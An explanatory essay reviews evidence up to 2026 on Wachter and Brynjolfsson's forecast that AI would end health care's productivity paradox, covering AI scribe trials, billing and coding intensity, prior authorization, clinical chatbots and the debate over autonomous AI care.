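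This is one person's experience, and organisations that seek outside help may have more trouble than most. But it directly challenges the claim that many were poised to change. If these organisations couldn't manage cheap changes that needed little technology, it isn't clear that better software would help. Still, Dr. Jayne's forecast was close to Wachter and Brynjolfsson's. Dr. Jayne expected major improvements to take years instead of decades.

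Later writers were more interested in redesign. Crowe and colleagues cite the essay for the caution that people should weigh their optimism against the unknown effects of generative AI on quality, safety, equity and ethics. But they also largely agree with Wachter and Brynjolfsson on workflow, warning that tools which simply add generative AI to dysfunctional or burdensome workflows have "a high likelihood of failure".

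Wachter and Brynjolfsson also advise against filling all the time AI frees up with more work. They favor balancing more patient visits with a better experience for patients and doctors. A clinic that took this advice might have happier doctors and more attentive visits but little gain in visits per hour. It could still pass the essay's test, under which gains in quality also count.

The family doctor Travis Bias, an executive at Solventum, raises the same issue about AI scribes in MedCity News' *Beyond Technology* (2025). He calls scribes the "long-awaited unicorn", but asks whether employers will respond by giving physicians more patients and tasks. He doubts that health care will have a productivity boom unless it also changes how it pays for care, divides up tasks and trains its workforce. He wants payment to reward better health instead of more visits. Hospital managers can't make that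 change by redesigning their clinics, because insurers set the payment rules.

Turken (2026), in *AI replacing doctors is not the point of AI in medicine*, discusses Wachter's productivity paradox without mentioning the essay. Turken, a UCSF physician who founded a health AI business, fears that medicine will repeat its mistake with EHRs, when it digitised the paper chart instead of reinventing it. He compares the phrase "AI doctor" to "horseless carriage", an early name that described the car only by what it replaced.

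Turken would rather ask which parts of health care should no longer require a doctor. His examples include swabs that patients take themselves and pharmacists in the UK and Australia who prescribe for minor ailments. By this standard, starting with notes and billing is timid, because it makes existing visits cheaper without addressing whether patients need them. However, Wachter and Brynjolfsson's order is safer, and Turken's examples mostly involve simple tests and minor illnesses.

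Baily and Kane, who do not cite the essay either, disagree with Cutler's team about timing. They accept that gains of 5–10% are possible, but expect the current US system to take much longer than five years to achieve them. They think doctors and hospitals have too much control over how they work, and too little financial reason to change it. They cite a 1997 study of the US, Germany and the UK, which found that differences in treatment were related to how each country paid its providers. They think five years might be achievable with strong enough incentives.

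Baily and Kane also describe how adoption could speed up. If a few progressive hospitals showed that AI saved money, others would copy them, and insurers would set their payments on the assumption that everyone was using it. "Much slower" than five years could still mean eight or nine, so their view is compatible with the later part of Wachter and Brynjolfsson's range. But Baily and Kane give less weight to what hospital leaders have learned and more to who pays hospitals and for what.

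## How have the predictions fared since 2023?

Wachter and Brynjolfsson predicted in late 2023 that health care would overcome the productivity paradox within 5 to 10 years, which means between late 2028 and late 2033. Only three years had passed by December 2026, so the evidence can strengthen or weaken this main forecast but can't settle it. They also made predictions about the early years. They thought that AI scribes and some back-office automation could make a big difference "relatively quickly", and that administrative uses would succeed before diagnosis and treatment did.

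### Time saved by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts a note for the clinician to check. Two research teams have tested scribes in randomised trials, which guard against bias from existing differences between doctors who choose to use a scribe and those who don't.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Over two months, the Nabla group's time writing notes fell by 9.5% compared with the control group's. The DAX group's fell by 1.7%, which may have been chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per visit with a scribe was probably larger.

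Scores for burnout, workload and exhaustion improved somewhat with both products, even though DAX saved little or no time. This might be because physicians no longer had to remember everything for the note, or because they knew whether they had a scribe and their expectations affected their answers. Physicians also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

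At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive Abridge's AI scribe in one of three waves. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, after they excluded some extreme readings. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. After-hours work fell by about 11 minutes, but the drop was not statistically significant. The gain in professional fulfilment was not significant either, according to Consultant360, a medical news site.

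Before-and-after surveys show large falls in burnout too. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, the burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a fall from 51% to 29%. The six-system study had no control group, so it can't separate the scribe's effect from the appeal of a new tool or from other changes that month. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review that includes both randomised trials, rates the evidence on documentation time as low-certainty. Its range of likely effects on burnout in a new setting includes no effect.

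The largest study, led by Lisa Rotenstein of UCSF, compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at five academic medical centres over more than two years. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% fall, but only 13 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. Their after-hours EHR work did not change measurably. The researchers suggest, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, that clinicians may have spent the saved time on other tasks, such as answering patients' messages or checking documentation for accuracy.

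With AI scribes, primary care clinicians saved nearly 27 minutes a day on documentation, as did clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits. Only 32% of users used one that often. Better training might raise the average saving by getting more clinicians to use scribes frequently, though the heaviest users may be the people whom scribes suit best.

### Extra visits and revenue

In Rotenstein's study, scribe users also saw half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7%. The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, which the researchers call a "conservative lower bound" on the financial benefit.

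Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health between January 2023 and April 2025. They compared how each physician's billing changed after adopting a scribe with how non-adopters' billing changed over the same weeks. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars.

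Physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than those who didn't, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week, although the plausible range ran from almost none to about one and a half. Billing in the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more convincing. But physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and early adopters may have been ready to take on more work anyway.

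| Study | Design | Clinicians | Time on notes | Extra visits a week | Extra revenue per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised, two months | 238 | Down 9.5% with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | – | – |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised, three waves | 66 | Down about 20 minutes a day | – | – |
| Mass General Brigham | Comparison of users and non-users, five centres | Over 8,500 | Down 16 minutes a day | 0.5 | About $2,000 a year |
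| Holmgren and colleagues | Comparison of users and non-users, one health system | 1,565 | – | 0.80 | $3,044 a year |

UCSF did not require physicians who used scribes to see more patients, so it resembles the hypothetical clinic that buys software without redesigning its work. Its results were slightly better than that clinic's. The study does not show how much more the physicians might have gained if UCSF had also changed their schedules.

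In Wisconsin, the software saved money more directly by replacing virtual scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians using these scribes fell from 250 to 35 and that costs fell by $4.4 million. A hospital that never paid for virtual scribes can't save money this way.

These gains may not reach patients or insurers. In March 2026, while discussing his book *A Giant Leap* on the health policy podcast Tradeoffs, Wachter said that a health system that saves a few minutes of documentation will probably "pocket that", perhaps by adding one patient to each doctor's daily schedule. He called scribes "a single", not a home run, and valued them mainly as a proof of principle that would build trust for harder uses. The essay had made a stronger claim, that scribes could make a big difference.

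Wachter saw larger potential savings elsewhere. He cited estimates that 30% of health care costs are administrative, and said one could imagine effective AI removing a third of that. This would save 10% of the $5 trillion the US spends on health care each year, or about $500 billion, before paying for the AI. AI could also steer doctors toward a $2,000 drug that works as well as a $20,000 one, but a health system that earns more from the expensive drug could set up its software to recommend that one instead.

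### Replies, bills and prior authorization

AI-drafted replies to patients did not save physicians time in an early study. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale and colleagues studied physicians at UC San Diego who received AI drafts in 2023. The physicians spent about 22% more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were about 18% longer. Patients may have liked the longer replies.

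The software works for billing, but its benefit to the country is disputed. Insurers usually pay more when the doctor's note shows that a visit was complex, so an AI scribe that records every condition mentioned can justify a higher bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas oncology study in which scribes raised documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also note that vendors have begun to sell scribes as a way to raise revenue as well as to relieve burnout.

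A higher bill can be honest, because busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how hard a decision was. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation, and gave AI-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 and human-written ones 5.94. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether their physicians had provided more care, coded it more accurately or exaggerated it. The insurer pays more in all three cases, but patients get more care only in the first.

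Insurers say the cost is already large. A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis linked AI coding tools to $663 million in extra inpatient spending over three years (summarised in Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*), and more aggressive coding to at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. According to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, many maternity patients had a diagnosis on their bill but never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for it. Blue Cross plans pay these bills, so they have an interest in the finding. Digital Health Insights (2026) cautions that the research leaves many questions unanswered.

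*Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing*, by the market research company Trilliant Health, found that six large health systems billed more visits at the higher levels after adopting scribes. The company acknowledges that doctors may have under-coded in the past. It also reports that coding levels rose in emergency departments, urgent care and other outpatient settings between 2018 and 2023, mostly before generative AI scribes were common. Some of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

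Insurers have started to respond. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two most complex kinds of visit by one level unless the record clearly supported them. Holmgren and colleagues had found no increase in denied claims, but their data ended six months before Cigna's policy began. A count of denials could also miss this tactic, because the insurer still pays the claim at a lower rate.

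The same contest is occurring in prior authorization, where providers can use AI to write requests and insurers can use it to review them. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that this was producing more back-and-forth between the two sides, or "bot wars". The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said that AI could make the process more efficient but that nobody had an incentive to use it that way. The insurers' trade group replied that health plans were simplifying prior authorization and using AI responsibly.

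Peterson's study came out of a workshop of providers and insurers, so it reports what informed people with opposing interests were seeing, but it doesn't measure how much each side's gains offset the other's. Pearson acknowledged that there were no good data yet for 2025, when scribes spread widely. Still, the pattern fits redistribution, one of the explanations for the productivity paradox that Brynjolfsson listed in 1993.

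The US Government Accountability Office concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that the overall effect of these tools on health care spending was uncertain. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are using Medicare claims to work out how much of any change in spending comes from extra visits, which would be a gain in productivity, and how much comes from more intensive coding, which would be a transfer of money.

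### Did administration come first?

Doctors began using AI for clinical questions before administrative AI had proved itself. OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers such questions from medical journals and professional guidelines. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Wachter told the physician Kevin Pho that two years earlier all his residents would have named UpToDate, a reference work written by experts, as their main source, and that now they would all name OpenEvidence. This is one department chair's impression of his own trainees, so it doesn't show how common the change is nationally.

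Chatbots appeal to doctors because they can describe a particular patient. Wachter's example was asking for the right dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old with a clot in the lung, poor kidney function and a past stomach or bowel bleed. Before UpToDate added its own chatbot, it could give the usual dose but could not take those details into account. Answering such a question comes close to recommending treatment, which Wachter and Brynjolfsson had expected AI to do later.

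OpenEvidence spread quickly because no hospital had to buy it. Advertising pays for it, and doctors can use it on their own phones. Concerns about patient privacy then gave institutions a reason to bring the tool under their own control. Individuals can adopt tools faster than organisations, but this doesn't fully justify the prediction, because Wachter and Brynjolfsson wrote about what would succeed first, not only about software that hospitals buy.

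The prediction fails only if clinical tools bring clear benefits first, though, and popularity doesn't prove a benefit. Researchers have measured how scribes affect time, visits and revenue, but Wachter's evidence for OpenEvidence is that doctors like it. Doctors also use it more like Quick Medical Reference than like the earlier diagnostic "oracle".

Patients adopted generative AI even faster. Wachter told Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026) that "millions and millions" of them were entering symptoms into general chatbots. He thinks this is riskier than a doctor using the same software, because a patient may not know which of 50 facts matter or which of four suggested diagnoses is absurd. He wants tools for patients that ask questions the way a doctor would.

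### Could AI do better without the doctor?

In August 2026 the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argued in a JAMA article that autonomous AI would probably provide better care than doctors who use AI. They projected that AI would be ready for some medical tasks by 2030 (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). If they are right, the largest gains could come from diagnosis and treatment within the 5 to 10 years that Wachter and Brynjolfsson predicted. Wachter and Brynjolfsson would then be correct about the timing, but the order in which they expected gains would be in doubt.

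Wachter agreed that AI often outperforms doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may worsen the result by intervening. He doubted that AI could get those facts from patients. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. He also compared doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors, and suggested that people might recognise what else doctors contribute only after it is gone.

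In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant changed "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a "bad headache", which they thought a real patient would never do. They cited a test in which expert physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for doctors. They also cited a study of 461 real visits in which an AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who could see the AI's recommendations.

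They responded to the doorman comparison by saying that doormen don't kill people. They cited an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and argued that keeping a less accurate doctor involved would cause deaths.

Their criticism of the Oxford study is reasonable, but the AMIE test didn't involve real illness either, because it used actors as patients. The study of 461 visits is stronger because the patients were real, although better recommendations don't necessarily make patients healthier. Sumant Ranji, a UCSF physician, also urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing medicine's decades of trying to improve quality.

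Wachter now accepts that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary. His remaining disagreement is about how much patients value the other things doctors do, and how long they will continue to. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported that the American Medical Association published a framework that month insisting that physicians remain central to care.

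### Wachter on the pace of change

In 2023 Wachter said that health care leaders were less naïve than before, but by 2026 he was less sure of them. When Tradeoffs asked whether more leaders were ready to invest in using their data, he said that might be "a little too optimistic", and that most were not well informed about AI. Until a couple of years earlier, UCSF had employed perhaps 20 people to analyse its data, out of a staff of about 30,000. The Atlanta Braves baseball team, where his son works, had about the same number in a staff of 500. He thought the difference was accountability, since hospitals face much less pressure to improve than baseball teams face to win.

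Wachter expected adoption to be "slow" and "bumpy" but inevitable, because hospitals could not afford or find enough staff to continue as they were. He also predicted that AI would replace no doctors or nurses in the next 5 to 10 years. UCSF could not hire radiologists fast enough, although people had long expected their jobs to be among the first that AI replaced.

AI scribes were the exception to slow adoption. Wachter told Pho that in two years they had become almost expected in a medical practice. But in an American Medical Association survey cited by the Government Accountability Office, the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose only from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Wachter said hospitals were cautious about other tools and could manage only a few projects at once, and that many might wait for whatever Epic, the dominant EHR company, built next. In October 2026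 he told IHI that health care had started with scribes and appointment scheduling but was "still in the last century".

Wachter most feared a widely publicised error in which AI killed a patient. He told Pho that the backlash could set the field back five years. The early and late ends of the essay's forecast are also five years apart, so such a delay could turn a success in 2030 into a failure. The risk of such an error is another reason he favours starting with notes and record summaries, where he thinks mistakes usually do less harm.

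### Brynjolfsson on national productivity

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had become visible in the US economy. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Official statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, which implies that output per worker rose. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

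He added that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He was unsure whether there would be a J-curve for AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics was more convinced, but his evidence came from information and communication technology, where output had risen while employment fell.

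Even if Brynjolfsson is right about the national productivity gain, hospitals may have contributed little to it. Wachter told Tradeoffs that over the past 20 years, health care has usually responded to problems by hiring more people. A gain that comes from the economy growing with almost no new jobs could easily have happened in other industries.
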